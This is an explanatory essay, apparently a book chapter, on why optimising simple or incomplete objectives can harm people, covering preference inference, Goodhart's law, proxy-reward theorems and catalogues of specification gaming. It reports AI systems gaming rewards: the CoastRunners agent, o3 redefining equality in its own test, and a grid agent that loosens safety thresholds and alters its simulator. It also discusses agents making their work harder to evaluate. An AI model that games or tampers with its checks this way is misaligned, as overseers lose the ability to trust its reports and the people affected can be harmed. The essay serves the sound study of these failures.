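Suppose the machine keeps whichever option has the higher score, where score = −length + w × welfare. The number w is how much extra length the machine accepts for one more unit of welfare. In training, the file scores −20 and the virus scores −200 − 10w, so the file wins for any w above −18. Machines with w = 0, w = 5 and w = 50 therefore all choose correctly every time in training, even though the one with w = 0 selects only for simplicity.

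In deployment, the biosphere scores −900 + 100w and the microbe scores −40, so the biosphere scores higher only if w exceeds 8.6. The machines with w = 5 and w = 50, which nobody could have told apart by their work on files, therefore choose differently. The first gives the biosphere −400 and picks the microbe, even though it gives welfare positive weight. The second gives the biosphere 4,100 and saves it.

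A million more short harmless files and long viruses would not help, because the machine gets them all right with any w of zero or more. Cases in which the harmless file is longer than the virus would help, as they would have with 1211, but only if the difference in length is large enough relative to the harm. Suppose the trainers teach the machine to keep a harmless file of length 60 and delete a virus of length 30, again with a welfare of −10. Then w must be above 3, which still allows the machine that picks the microbe. With a harmless file of length 400 and the same virus, w would have to be above 37, and the biosphere would be safe, assuming that the machine applies the same formula to worlds as to files.

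Description lengths depend on the language used. If a designer added a one-bit symbol for "the biosphere as it now stands", the length of that description would fall from 900 bits to 1, and even the machine with w = 0 would save the biosphere. Further data can correct for an odd choice of language in prediction, but not in a machine that prefers things with short descriptions for their own sake, because no observation can show that its preference is mistaken.

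Suppose instead that the machine has no built-in preference for simplicity and is trying to work out what its trainers want. "They want the shorter item" and "they want the harmless item" both fit everything the trainers have done. The first is much easier to state, because a full account of harm would have to cover what people need and how things can hurt them. Occam's razor therefore favours the wrong goal, even when used properly as a rule for beliefs. Real neural networks also tend to learn simple functions, so they could make the same mistake as an ideal reasoner.

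### Inferring what people want

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask whether a machine could learn what people want by watching what they do and choosing the simplest explanation. Engineers call this kind of inference inverse reinforcement learning. It usually assumes that people act rationally apart from random error, but people also make systematic mistakes, so a man who keeps missing his train may not want to miss it.

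Armstrong and Mindermann therefore divide the explanation of behaviour into two parts. A reward function R specifies how much the person values each action in each situation. A planner p turns a reward function into a policy, and contains all the person's skill, biases and blunders. A pair (p, R) fits the person if p(R) equals the policy the person follows. To make the problem as easy as possible, they give the machine the entire policy, including what the person would do in situations that never arise.

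Even so, the machine can fit any reward function to the policy by pairing that function with a planner that ignores rewards and always produces the observed behaviour. Three of the possible pairs are especially simple, but none would be useful to a machine meant to help the person. In the first, the person wants nothing and acts as they do regardless. In the second, they are perfectly rational and want, at every moment, to do exactly what they do. In the third, they are perfectly irrational and always pick the action they like least.

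Armstrong and Mindermann prove that Occam's razor doesn't rule out these pairs, even though they seem contrived. Suppose the simplest pair that fits the policy has length K. Applying its planner to its reward gives the policy, and a few more lines of code turn the policy into any of the three useless pairs. Each useless pair therefore has length at most K + c, where c is the length of the added code. The proof assumes a language in which such basic operations are short, which excludes languages rigged to favour one answer.

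More worryingly, they prove that the correct pair, if there is one, has a reversed version that is about as short and produces the same behaviour. The reversed reward counts everything the person loves as hateful, and the reversed planner has the person pursue whatever scores worst. The two reversals cancel out and add only two minus signs. But a machine that served the reversed reward would work against everything the person wanted.

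A hand of poker illustrates this. Alice holds a full house, and Bob can beat her only with four tens. He is unlikely to have them, but he has been playing very confidently. Alice calls. She may want the money and believe, based on the odds, that she has the better hand. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and believe, based on his confidence, that he has the tens. The call fits both explanations, even though the two rewards are exact opposites in this hand. Armstrong and Mindermann suggest that examining the procedure in Alice's head could show which explanation is right, but only if the observer already knew what its parts stood for.

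The rest of their case is less secure because it has no proof. They argue that any pair people would find reasonable is much longer than the useless ones. It would have to specify every bias in detail, such as why an irrelevant number shifts people's bids for chocolate more than their bids for wine. People also disagree about what counts as a bias, across cultures and sometimes with their own earlier judgements. And philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple way to infer preferences from behaviour without finding one.

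### Whether simplicity might be enough after all

One published reply accepts the proofs but not the conclusion. It grants that the reasonable pair is complicated, but so is human behaviour. The pair's complexity counts against it only if there is a shorter way to generate that behaviour, and perhaps there isn't. If people do act by planning towards goals, the shortest program for their behaviour may contain the true planner and the true reward. The three useless pairs would then have to contain that program plus a few lines of their own, so the true pair would be slightly shorter.

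The reply adds that the argument would also count against Occam's razor in physics, where most people still trust it. Physicists explain events by laws and initial conditions, and that division has useless versions as well. The universe might have begun as an empty void, with a law listing everything that was going to happen, or the initial conditions might have contained the whole of history, with laws that do nothing.

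Armstrong answers that physicists are trying to predict, and a machine can predict a person perfectly without dividing the policy into planner and reward. Unlimited data and computing power would solve the physicist's problem, but somebody who could foresee a person's every action would still have to decide which of them were mistakes. Armstrong's main point, in the post *Preferences and biases, the information argument*, is that preferences and biases together contain more information than behaviour does. Armstrong compares this to two compressed files. One unpacks into a picture, and the other has to be longer because it unpacks into the same picture plus another, largely independent one. The extra picture is the account of the person's biases, which is almost blank for the useless pairs.

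Armstrong's *toy model of preference bias and extra information* works this out for a chocolate auction. A bidder offers €40 for milk chocolate and €30 for dark, and bids €10 more if the auctioneer has just mentioned the number 60, or €10 less after the number 0. The most obvious explanation is that the bidder prefers milk chocolate and is swayed by irrelevant numbers. They may also be fully rational and enjoy naming prices close to numbers they have just heard, or they may prefer dark chocolate and bid more for milk only because the auctioneer calls it "sweet" and the dark "sour". Armstrong lists six explanations that produce identical bids, so identifying the right one takes about 2.6 bits of information beyond the bids.

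Further experiments seem to offer a solution. If bidders could choose the number, someone who enjoyed matching their bid to it would choose 0 and pay less. Armstrong replies that this test seems decisive only because people already assume a lot about one another, such as that bidders would rather keep their money.

The reply identifies a real gap. Armstrong concedes that the proofs about the useless pairs are much stronger than the argument that the true pair is longer, and that a simple route from behaviour to biases might exist, although nobody has found one. Pairs that are "about as simple" as each other can also differ greatly in probability. Under Solomonoff's weights, a true pair ten bits shorter than its rivals would be 1,024 times as probable as each of them.

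But that margin would depend on the language, and more observation would never widen it, because all the pairs predict the same behaviour. This matters little in physics, where two theories that agree about every possible observation are equally good for building a bridge. But a machine that acts on people's behalf could harm them if it mistook a reward for its exact opposite. So even if the reply is right, relying on simplicity alone would be rash.

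Armstrong and Mindermann think people understand each other because they share *normative assumptions*, which are beliefs about what others are likely to want and what counts as a mistake. People do not get these beliefs from observation alone, and a machine would need some of them from its designers. Armstrong suggests it might be enough to give a machine that already understands human concepts a body of psychological research and tell it to treat the findings as roughly true.

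### Oversimplified ethics

The short story *The Simplest Good* imagines machines that make a related mistake about morality. Their makers train them on a constitution and let them build up precedents, as judges do. At first this goes very well, and the machines cut cancer deaths, settle a crisis over Taiwan and end factory farming. Then they extend their concern to plants, to cells in a laboratory dish and to the silicon in computer chips. Finally, they decide that existence is suffering and send out probes to freeze the universe.

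The researcher Sarah Chen worried at the start that the machines might overfit, or fit the quirks of the training examples too closely. In her last paper, she concludes that they underfitted, or learned a rule too simple to capture the pattern. The rule equated moral progress with the steady removal of boundaries, and the machines kept removing them. Chen writes that ethics "requires boundaries as much as inclusion".

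Unlike 1211, which gave welfare no weight, these machines give it enormous weight but count only one component of it. Suppose the biosphere's welfare of 100 consists of 300 units of happiness minus 200 of suffering. A machine that counts only the suffering scores the biosphere at −200 and a frozen universe at 0, so a larger w strengthens its preference for the frozen universe.

A comment below the story makes much the same objection, that people also have happy moments and a machine could try to increase them. Another quotes the series description, which calls the series' disasters implausible. The story is weak evidence about machines, but it identifies a mistake a moral theorist could make. Chen's diagnosis needs some care, though, because, as she acknowledges, people also made moral progress by dropping exceptions, such as those that excluded women and the poor. In those cases the simpler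 rule was better. Simplicity can suggest which exceptions to question, but it cannot show that an exception is unjustified.

### Simple plans in an emergency

Simplicity is still useful to somebody who has to act, because a simple plan is often quicker to carry out, less likely to break down and easier to check. These advantages matter most in an emergency.

A simpler plan can be more robust because it has fewer steps that can fail. Suppose each step works 95% of the time, failures are independent, and every step has to succeed. A plan with three steps then works 86% of the time, and one with ten steps works only 60% of the time. But some extra steps are backups, which make a plan more reliable. Using one pump that works 90% of the time is simpler than using two, but with two there is a 99% chance that at least one works.

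Speed does not always go with simplicity either. "Try every route and take the fastest" is a very short instruction that could take hours to follow, whereas a thick book of routes worked out in advance gives an answer at once. Armstrong and Mindermann discuss measures of complexity that add a charge for running time to the length of the program, which would suit emergency planners better than length alone. (They argue that such measures do not rescue the razor from their own result.)

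A short plan is easier to check, because more people can read it in time and notice what is missing. But its length is no evidence of whether it is good. "Sterilise the whole coast" is short and easy to understand, and would kill millions. A simple plan also doesn't necessarily lead to a simple world. "Leave the reef alone" is about as short as "poison the reef" but preserves far more complexity.

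These advantages matter only because they improve results, and a planner who estimates the results properly has already counted them. Suppose the three-step plan would save 1,000 people if it worked, and the ten-step plan 2,000. The expected numbers saved are about 860 and 1,200, so the ten-step plan is better even after allowing for its higher risk of failure. A planner who then penalised complexity would count the same drawback twice, and could choose the plan expected to save fewer people.

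A complicated plan may carry risks that the planner cannot estimate, including some that nobody has thought of, which is a good reason to use simplicity as a tie-breaker. The planner compares plans by their expected effect on people and takes the simpler one only if the estimates are too close to separate. Under this rule, the planner would never choose the world of one microbe over the biosphere, because welfare is 0 in the first and 100 in the second.

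The rule still needs a strict definition of a tie. In a world of eight billion people, treating plans within 1% of each other as equal could mean ignoring 80 million deaths. Small concessions can also add up. If a planner revises a plan fifty times, each time accepting a simpler version that is 1% worse, the final plan keeps only about 60% of the original benefit. The planner can prevent this by comparing each new version with the best plan found so far, not just with the previous version.

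## Arguments and theorems about objectives that leave out human welfare

Node 1211 sacrifices the biosphere because it has learned to prefer simple systems. A machine without that preference could do as much harm if its objective left out human welfare and it could score higher by using up what people need to live. Writers made this argument in stories and essays long before anyone tried to prove it.

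### From the monkey's paw to the paperclip machine

Checkers programs of the late 1950s could beat their own programmers after ten to twenty hours of learning. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, took this as a warning in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). He argued that a machine can escape control just by acting faster than people can understand its actions. A bottle factory programmed for maximum output may bankrupt its owner with unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. A machine that learns to fight wars would have to learn from war games, because enough real wars to train it would probably wipe out humanity. If the rules for winning the game differ from what the country wants, the machine may win on points even if the nation does not survive.

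Wiener compares such machines to the magic in folk tales, which takes every wish literally. In W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", a man wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation for his son's death in a factory. Wiener concludes that if people cannot interrupt a machine, they should make sure that "the purpose put into the machine" is what they actually want. His warning applies when people have described their purpose incompletely and cannot step in before the damage is done. The second condition would not hold in a slower factory, where the owner would notice the full warehouse and switch off the line.

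Yudkowsky's essay *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* replaces the monkey's paw with an Outcome Pump, an imaginary time machine that keeps resetting the world until it gets the outcome its user has specified. The user's mother is trapped in a burning building. The pump does not understand English, so the user shows it her photograph and makes a reset less likely the farther she gets from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and throws her body clear. Distance was a sensible proxy for rescue, because people who get away from a burning building are usually alive. A user who adds that she must be alive has still not ruled out brain damage. Yudkowsky concludes that no wish is safe unless it contains the whole of human morality. (Whether language models escape the problem because they understand what people mean is a question for experiments.)

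The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Superintelligence* (2014), uses the term perverse instantiation for cases where a system meets the criteria of its goal in a way that violates its makers' intentions. A very capable machine told to make people smile might paralyse their faces into a grin. Bostrom's best-known example, which *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) retells, is a superintelligent AI programmed to make as many paperclips as possible. The machine makes what its owners asked for, but because its goal leaves out human welfare, it could also use the matter and energy that people depend on.

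In 2014 the computer scientist Stuart Russell argued that if an objective depends on only some of the variables a system controls, the system will often push the others to extreme values, and people may care about one of those variables. For example, a planner scored only on how fast it drains a flooded district could divert all of a hospital's electricity to the pumps.

### What has to go wrong

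This argument works only if the search is powerful enough to reach the harmful option. Suppose that, without the Outcome Pump, there is a 1 in 10 chance that firefighters would bring the mother out within twenty minutes and a 1 in a million chance that an explosion would throw her out. If the pump resets only the futures in which she is still inside after twenty minutes, a rescue remains 100,000 times as likely as an explosion. But if the user demands that she be 100 metres away within five seconds, no firefighter could move her that fast, and an explosion is almost the only way to meet the demand.

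The objective must also omit something that people value, but omission alone does no harm. Every usable objective leaves out almost everything, and the machine cannot affect most of what is left out. A bottle factory's output target, for example, does not need to mention rainfall in another country. An objective can also protect something without mentioning it. If the factory needs healthy workers to make bottles, the output target is a reason to look after them.

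That protection lasts only as long as the factory needs the workers. Once it can replace them with robots, their health and the output target compete for the same money. A conflict between what an objective counts and what it omits can therefore appear as a machine becomes more capable, even if the objective stays the same. The harm can also be far greater than the gain, because a machine that gives no weight to a river will poison it to produce one extra bottle.

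### The omitted-attribute theorem

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) formalises Russell's point. In its model, the world has several attributes, and people want more of each. A constraint limits how much of all the attributes the world can hold at once, and each attribute has a minimum level. A robot receives a proxy objective that counts only some of the attributes, and it gradually increases that proxy as far as possible.

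The first proof shows that if the robot settles into a final state, every attribute omitted from its objective is at its lowest possible value. If one were higher, the robot could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute included in its objective. That would increase its score, so the state could not have been final.

For example, a town has 100 units of resources to divide between flood defences (a) and medical care (b). The true value to the town is √a + √b, so each extra unit of either is worth less than the one before. The robot's proxy is √a. At the start, the town spends 30 units on each and leaves 40 unused.

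| Stage | a | b | Proxy | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 30 | 30 | 5.48 | 10.95 |
| Unused resources spent | 70 | 30 | 8.37 | 13.84 |
| Most medical care converted | 90 | 10 | 9.49 | 12.65 |
| Proxy at its maximum | 100 | 0 | 10.00 | 10.00 |

At first the robot helps, because it spends resources that nobody was using. After that it can build more defences only by taking from medical care. At a = 70 and b = 30, moving one more unit from care to defences raises the value of the defences by about 0.06 and lowers the value of the care by about 0.09. The proxy still keeps rising, and at its maximum the town is worse off than at the start.

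Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a system that recommends online content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and the true value is the sum of the four. The squares of the four can add up to at most 100, so the best the system can do is set each to 5, for a total of 20. If the proxy includes only revenue and engagement, the system raises those two to about 7.1 each and lets the others fall to zero, for a true value of about 14.1.

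### How much depends on the assumptions

The town's loss in the example is small and comes very late. True value stays above its starting level until a reaches about 99, so a robot that stopped anywhere before then would have done some good. A modest guarantee would also have prevented the loss. If the law forbids cutting medical care below 20 units, the robot ends at a = 80 and b = 20, with a true value of 13.42. The omitted attribute is at its floor, as the theorem requires, but the town is much better off than at the start.

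Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell need stronger conditions to get a disaster. They prove that fully optimising any incomplete proxy can push true value below any given level if going far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or bad, and if at least one omitted attribute can fall low enough. Suppose the town cannot survive without some medical care, so that true value is ln a + ln b. True value starts at 6.80 and has returned to that level by a = 90. It is about zero when b has shrunk to 0.01, and it has no lower limit as b approaches zero.

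Suppose instead that every unit of defences or care is always worth the same, so that true value is a + b. The robot then ends at a = 100 with a true value of 100, up from 60, which is the best possible result. Care has fallen to zero, but the town is no worse off because defences are a perfect substitute for it. The theorem therefore applies better to things like food, oxygen and medical care, which people cannot replace with large amounts of something else.

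The model also assumes that the robot can trade attributes in arbitrarily small steps. Real planners often choose from a short list. If the only available plans were the first three rows above, the robot would pick the one with a true value of 12.65, which is not the best plan but is still better than the starting point.

Finally, the example assumes that the robot doesn't waste resources. A wasteful robot might go straight from a = b = 30 to a = 31 and b = 0, which raises the proxy slightly and cuts true value to 5.57. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that if such waste is possible, the only sure way to avoid a loss is to switch the robot off immediately. If the robot never wastes resources, and the proxy counts the attributes that people currently care about most, then small enough improvements in the proxy also raise true value. But this guarantee fails when the town is already running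 well, at a = b = 50, because both attributes matter equally there and every further unit of defences lowers true value.

### Proxies with the wrong weights

One way to avoid these results would be to count everything that matters. The philosopher Sven Neth has objected that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider only proxies that leave attributes out, although a proxy might include them all in simplified form. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) take up this suggestion in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, using proxies that always increase when any attribute improves but may weight the attributes differently than people do.

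Optimising such a proxy at least wastes nothing, because it ends at a point where no attribute can improve without a loss in another. Cross and colleagues prove that each of these points can be reached by optimising some proxy of this kind, so the result can be as bad as the worst of them. Their example is a restaurant run by a machine whose objective includes both the number of meals and customer satisfaction. With the wrong weights, the machine may produce as many meals as possible and satisfy nobody.

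In the town, roughly correct weights are good enough. If the proxy is √a + 0.5√b, which gives medical care half its proper weight, the robot stops at a = 80 and b = 20. True value is then 13.42, or 95% of the maximum of 14.14. If the proxy gives care a tenth of its proper weight, the robot stops with about one unit of care left, and true value is slightly below its starting level.

A proxy can also be right almost everywhere and still lead to the worst outcome. In another example from Cross and colleagues, a machine controls two railway switches. People value the four possible settings at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, the last being a crash. The machine assigns the same values to the first three but gives the crash a 1, so it chooses the crash. With twenty switches there are 1,048,576 settings, and a machine's values could match people's on all but one of them and still lead it to choose that one.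 A test on randomly chosen settings would almost certainly miss the error. Cross and colleagues prove that if states vary continuously, such a proxy always exists, however strict the limit on disagreement. Adding a very thin spike to the true values at the worst state produces one.

This shows only that such proxies exist. Cross and colleagues admit that the spike is not a natural shape and expect most proxies that pass a strict test to be good ones. Neural networks tend to learn simple functions, which may make isolated spikes unlikely, but any estimate of how unlikely would depend on the description language used.

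A small mistake can do harm in a less contrived way when a proxy rewards a means as if it were an end. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes an agent that earns a reward of M each time it reaches its final goal, after which it must spend a very long time in an ordinary state. The proxy also gives the agent M/20 for every step it stays at a stage that is useful only for reaching the goal. If a full round trip takes more than about twenty steps, the agent earns more by staying at that stage forever. Similarly, an emergency agency that received a little credit for every day its stores were full could learn to keep them full during a famine.

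### When a proxy is hackable

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell study the end point of optimisation, while Skalse and colleagues ask whether any improvement in the proxy, at any stage, could reduce the true return. J₁(π) is the expected return of policy π under the true reward, and J₂(π) is its expected return under the proxy. The two rewards are hackable if there are available policies π and π′ for which J₁(π) < J₁(π′) but J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

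In their example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each of which is worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning both other rooms. A proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, even though it leaves out the kitchen. Whenever it ranks one set of rooms above another, the higher-ranked set has at least one more counted room, which makes up for the kitchen if that is missing. In this three-room case, leaving out something of value is therefore safe, contrary to Yudkowsky's conclusion.

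The proxy is no longer safe if the robot can act at random. Suppose one robot tosses a coin to decide whether to clean the attic and cleans nothing else, while another always cleans only the kitchen. The first scores higher on the proxy (0.5 against 0) but lower by the owner's values (0.5 against 1).

Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens in general. If all policies are available, including random ones, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is trivial, meaning that it gives every policy the same return. A policy's return is a weighted sum of how often the policy takes each action in each state, so each reward defines a direction of improvement in the space of those frequencies. If the directions differ, some small change to the policy raises one return and lowers the other, and an agent that can adjust its probabilities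 freely can make that change. The result also holds among policies that score nearly as well as possible, because they too leave room for small changes in every direction.

Skalse and colleagues show that if an agent has a finite list of policies, there is a proxy that is unhackable without being trivial or a copy of the true ranking. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a condition missing from the original theorem. For instance, no such proxy exists when there are only two policies and they differ in value, because a proxy can only rank them correctly, which copies the true ranking, reverse them, which makes it hackable, or call them equal, which makes it trivial. The same paper extends the main result from wrong rewards to wrong predictions. An agent with exactly the right reward but an imperfect model of what its actions cause will misrank some pair of policies if it can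 choose from a wide enough range, and limiting it to a short list does not guarantee safety. A planner with a perfect objective and a faulty flood model can therefore make the same kind of mistake as one with a faulty objective.

The theorem applies to many systems, including language models, which choose their words by sampling from probabilities. But it gives little indication of how much harm to expect, because one misranked pair of policies is enough to satisfy the definition, however small the difference in value. The definition also includes harmless cases, in which the proxy gives an excellent policy a low rating. Skalse and colleagues remark that it matters little if a dishwashing reward undervalues solving climate change, because an agent learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve it.

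### Four forms of Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to break down once somebody uses it for control. David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant later distinguished four ways this happens: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. *Embedded Agency* (2019) and *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarise all four.

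Regressional Goodhart occurs when the proxy is imperfectly correlated with the goal. *Embedded Agency* gives the example of picking basketball players by height alone. Suppose a score is the sum of true quality and an independent error, both normally distributed with the same spread. A candidate who scores 4 points above average is then expected to be only 2 points better than average, because the other 2 points are expected to be luck. The highest scorer still has the highest expected quality, so the selector will be disappointed but not worse off, and can correct the forecast by halving the score's distance from the average.

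In the extremal form, optimisation moves outside the range where the proxy and the goal were correlated. The town's robot did this when it went past a = 70. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), this can also happen when training a language model, where high reward goes with real quality early on, but the model later reaches unfamiliar outputs whose scores depend mainly on superficial features. This form is harder to foresee because data from the ordinary range may show no sign of it.

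Causal Goodhart occurs when the proxy and the goal share a cause but changing the proxy does not advance the goal. A reward model that associates length with quality is prone to this failure. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) points out that informative answers may tend to be both long and good, but making an answer longer does not make it more informative.

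In the adversarial form, a person or system actively manipulates the proxy. Gao and colleagues thought the models in their experiments were too weak to do this and warned that their results might not hold for stronger ones. OpenAI's o3 has since come close to doing it by redefining the equality operation in its own test.

The distinction matters because the remedies differ. More precise measurement reduces regressional error, but measuring the length of answers more precisely would not make long answers any better.

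### Rare, enormous errors

Even regressional error can become serious if very large errors are common enough. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) studies a measure that equals the goal plus an error. If the error is normally distributed, Goodhart's law is weak. If the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, huge errors are more common than huge successes. The measure and the goal are then negatively correlated among the very highest scores, and choosing the top scorer mostly means choosing the largest error.

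*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) applies this idea to language models. Developers who train a model against a reward model often add a penalty for moving away from the original, or base, model. The penalty depends on the KL divergence, which measures how far the new model's output probabilities are from the base model's. They hope that a model that stays close to the base model cannot exploit errors in the reward very much.

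Suppose, though, that the reward model overrates the base model's outputs by more than x with probability 1/x², which is a heavy tail. Training could shift 1% of the model's answers to those overrated by more than 10,000. That would add at least about 100 to the average reward, at a divergence of only 0.13. Shifting the 1% to answers overrated by more than a million would add at least about 10,000 and raise the divergence only to 0.22. Users would get almost nothing from the higher score, because the other 99% of the answers would be unchanged.

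With normally distributed errors of standard deviation 1, the same trick would be hopeless, because an error of 10,000 is so improbable that moving 1% of the answers there would produce a divergence of about 500,000. Kwa and colleagues prove that when errors have light tails like these, relaxing the penalty lets true utility rise without limit. When errors have heavy tails, some policies earn unlimited reward but are no more useful than the base model. They call this outcome catastrophic, but while it wastes the training, the resulting model need not be dangerous.

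Kwa and colleagues also measured the tails of some existing reward models and found them consistent with light-tailed error. That is reassuring about those models, but many real-world quantities have heavy tails, and the researchers expect that future rewards might too. An emergency planner would have good reason to worry, because disaster losses vary enormously and a measure that misjudges a rare extreme case could be wrong by a huge amount.

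### How much an objective would have to contain

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, ask how much information a designer would have to supply to make a fixed objective safe. They consider a highly capable agent that receives an objective based only on outcomes and then learns about its environment. Their example is a coding agent for an electricity grid, which is rewarded for keeping outages low and for passing simulation tests. Most outages come from protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them and alters the simulator to let its code pass. The looser thresholds make a catastrophic blackout more likely. An incompetent agent would be harmless here because nobody would accept its code.

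A designer who foresaw this trick could forbid it, but there may be far too many others to list. Marklund and colleagues express the difficulty as a lower bound:

I ≥ D / p

*I* is the number of bits the proxy carries about what the designer wants. *p* is the best chance a capable agent has of bringing about any one outcome, averaged over the environments it might face. It matters because the designer does not know in advance which outcomes will be possible, so the objective has to cover many alternatives. *D* is the gap between the lowest acceptable value and the value that results from optimising a goal unrelated to anybody's wishes.

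Suppose the lowest acceptable value is 0.5, an unrelated goal yields about 0.01 after an allowance for variation, and p is one in a million. D is then about 2.3 bits, so the objective needs at least 2.3 million bits. That is roughly the text of a short novel, which is a feasible amount. Marklund and colleagues suggest far larger amounts, because describing one complete outcome for a coding agent might take terabytes and a plan might need millions or billions of them. But D depends on how rare safe outcomes are, which nobody has measured, and it reaches terabytes only if almost no outcome is safe.

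The bound also assumes that the value of one outcome gives no information about the value of another. Marklund and colleagues relax this assumption by grouping outcomes of equal value, but argue that this may not help much if the outcomes in a group tend to be possible or impossible together. Yet human preferences have a lot of structure. For example, the short condition "nobody dies" excludes an immense variety of outcomes. The theorem shows how an objective could need an impossible amount of detail, but does not establish whether objectives for real tasks do.

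*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026), a later paper by the same researchers, distinguishes harm from catastrophe. An agent does harm if the result is worse than the baseline, which is what would have happened without it. A robot that knocks over a vase does harm by that standard. To measure how much harm an agent does, the paper adds a second reference point, the value of a world whose course is unrelated to human preferences and has the simplest possible description. Node 1211's world of one microbe would be a fair approximation. The closer an agent brings the world's value to that point, the greater the catastrophe.

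The baseline for the town is 10.95, assuming nothing would have changed without the robot. If the second reference point is an empty town with a value of 0, the robot's final result of 10 covers about 9% of the distance between the two. By this measure the robot has done harm but is far from causing a catastrophe. With the logarithmic values, where people cannot survive without care, the same robot could cover the full distance or more.

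### Stopping in time

Many of these results describe what happens when optimisation is complete or when every policy is available. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) takes the danger seriously but points out that they do not show that every proxy is harmful or that stronger optimisation is always worse. Karwowski and colleagues' experiments support this, since the true reward eventually fell in only about a fifth of cases.

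Laidlaw's definition of reward hacking, which uses a reference policy, is less strict than that of Skalse and colleagues. As *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) states it, a proxy that correlates with the true reward under that policy is hackable only if optimising it fully gives a lower true return than the reference policy does. If the reference is the town's starting point, the robot's proxy meets this condition, since full optimisation gives 10 and the starting point gives 10.95. But if the town had begun with 20 units each of defences and care, worth 8.94, optimising the proxy fully would have left it better off.

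Marklund and colleagues prove a result they call Goldilocks' Law. If policies that look equally good beforehand differ in how good they really are, then however little information the designer can give, optimising some proxy to a limited extent will improve on the starting level. This counters the claim that only a complete statement of human values could be useful. It is also a reason to consider methods that limit optimisation, such as quantilisers, which pick at random from the better-scoring actions.

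The law does not provide a way to find the right amount of pressure, and neither does the proxy. In the town, the proxy rises smoothly from 5.48 to 10, with nothing to mark the point at which the robot starts to do damage. Somebody has to watch medical care as well, though a town that can measure care well enough to know when to stop could have included it in the objective. Watching is still easier than writing a formula, because people can often recognise that a hospital is failing without being able to say in advance what it needs.

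The system might also interfere with its own evaluation. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, distinguish two situations. In the first, which they analyse with proofs, the agent leaves the evaluation alone and moves its effort from qualities the evaluation misses to those it covers, so better evaluation can improve the result. In the second, the agent also spends effort on making its work harder to evaluate. They conjecture, but have not proved, that a capable enough agent will move from the first to the second. If they are right, evaluators could see less of the harm as the system becomes able to do more of it.

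## Collected cases of specification gaming

A theorem can show that some proxy would mislead an optimiser, but not which mistakes designers make in practice. Researchers long relied on stories to learn about those mistakes, and mostly told them to each other in the laboratory or at conferences. In 2018, researchers on two projects wrote many of these stories down.

### How the collections were made

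In *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018) gathered stories from people who evolve programs, robots and simulated creatures by computer. They sent a call to the field's mailing lists, received 90 submissions and chose 32 anecdotes for a "greatest hits" collection. The contributors became co-authors, so most of the accounts are first-hand. Some concern scores that did not match what the researcher wanted, or bugs that the evolving programs exploited. The rest describe valid solutions that exceeded expectations, or results that resembled something in nature.

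In April 2018 Victoria Krakovna of DeepMind merged several existing lists into a master list of 30 examples, with an online form where anyone could submit more. Krakovna includes a case only if it meets the definition of specification gaming and is clearly a hack, not just a poor solution. The list had about 60 entries by April 2020, but a copy saved in April 2024, *Specification Gaming Examples*, has only 62. The newest entry, from 2021, is about a simulated robot that earned reward for forward speed and spun until the simulator's arithmetic overflowed.

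The two collections overlap, since 14 of the 62 entries credit Lehman and colleagues. Many entries cite research papers, but one relies on a tweet about a robot vacuum cleaner that learned to drive backwards because it had no rear bumper sensors, and another relies on a comment in an online forum.

Collectors of these cases sometimes disagree about what counts as specification gaming. Adrian Thompson evolved a circuit on a reconfigurable chip to tell a high-frequency signal from a lower one. It worked perfectly, but only on that chip and at the laboratory's temperature, and it depended on components that were not connected to the main circuit. Lehman and colleagues place it among the valid solutions, while the master list counts it as gaming. Either view is reasonable, depending on whether the goal was to make that one chip work in that room or to produce a design that could be copied.

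### Rewards for intermediate steps

The best-known case comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). CoastRunners is a boat-racing video game, and most people would say the goal is to finish quickly and ahead of the other boats. But the game gives points for hitting targets along the route and none for progress around the course. OpenAI assumed that the score would reflect the race and included the game in an internal benchmark for learning agents. The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could circle and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, rammed other boats and went the wrong way, yet it scored on average 20% more than human players.

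OpenAI doesn't report a fix for this agent but suggests some ideas. The agent could imitate human players, most of whom try to finish, or people could rate its driving. It could also infer a sensible reward from many similar games, though this might carry over mistakes, such as treating driving off the road as a minor fault where it is serious.

Krakovna and colleagues attribute the boat's behaviour to bad reward shaping. Shaping means rewarding an agent for steps towards a goal, which can make learning easier but can also change which policy receives the most reward.

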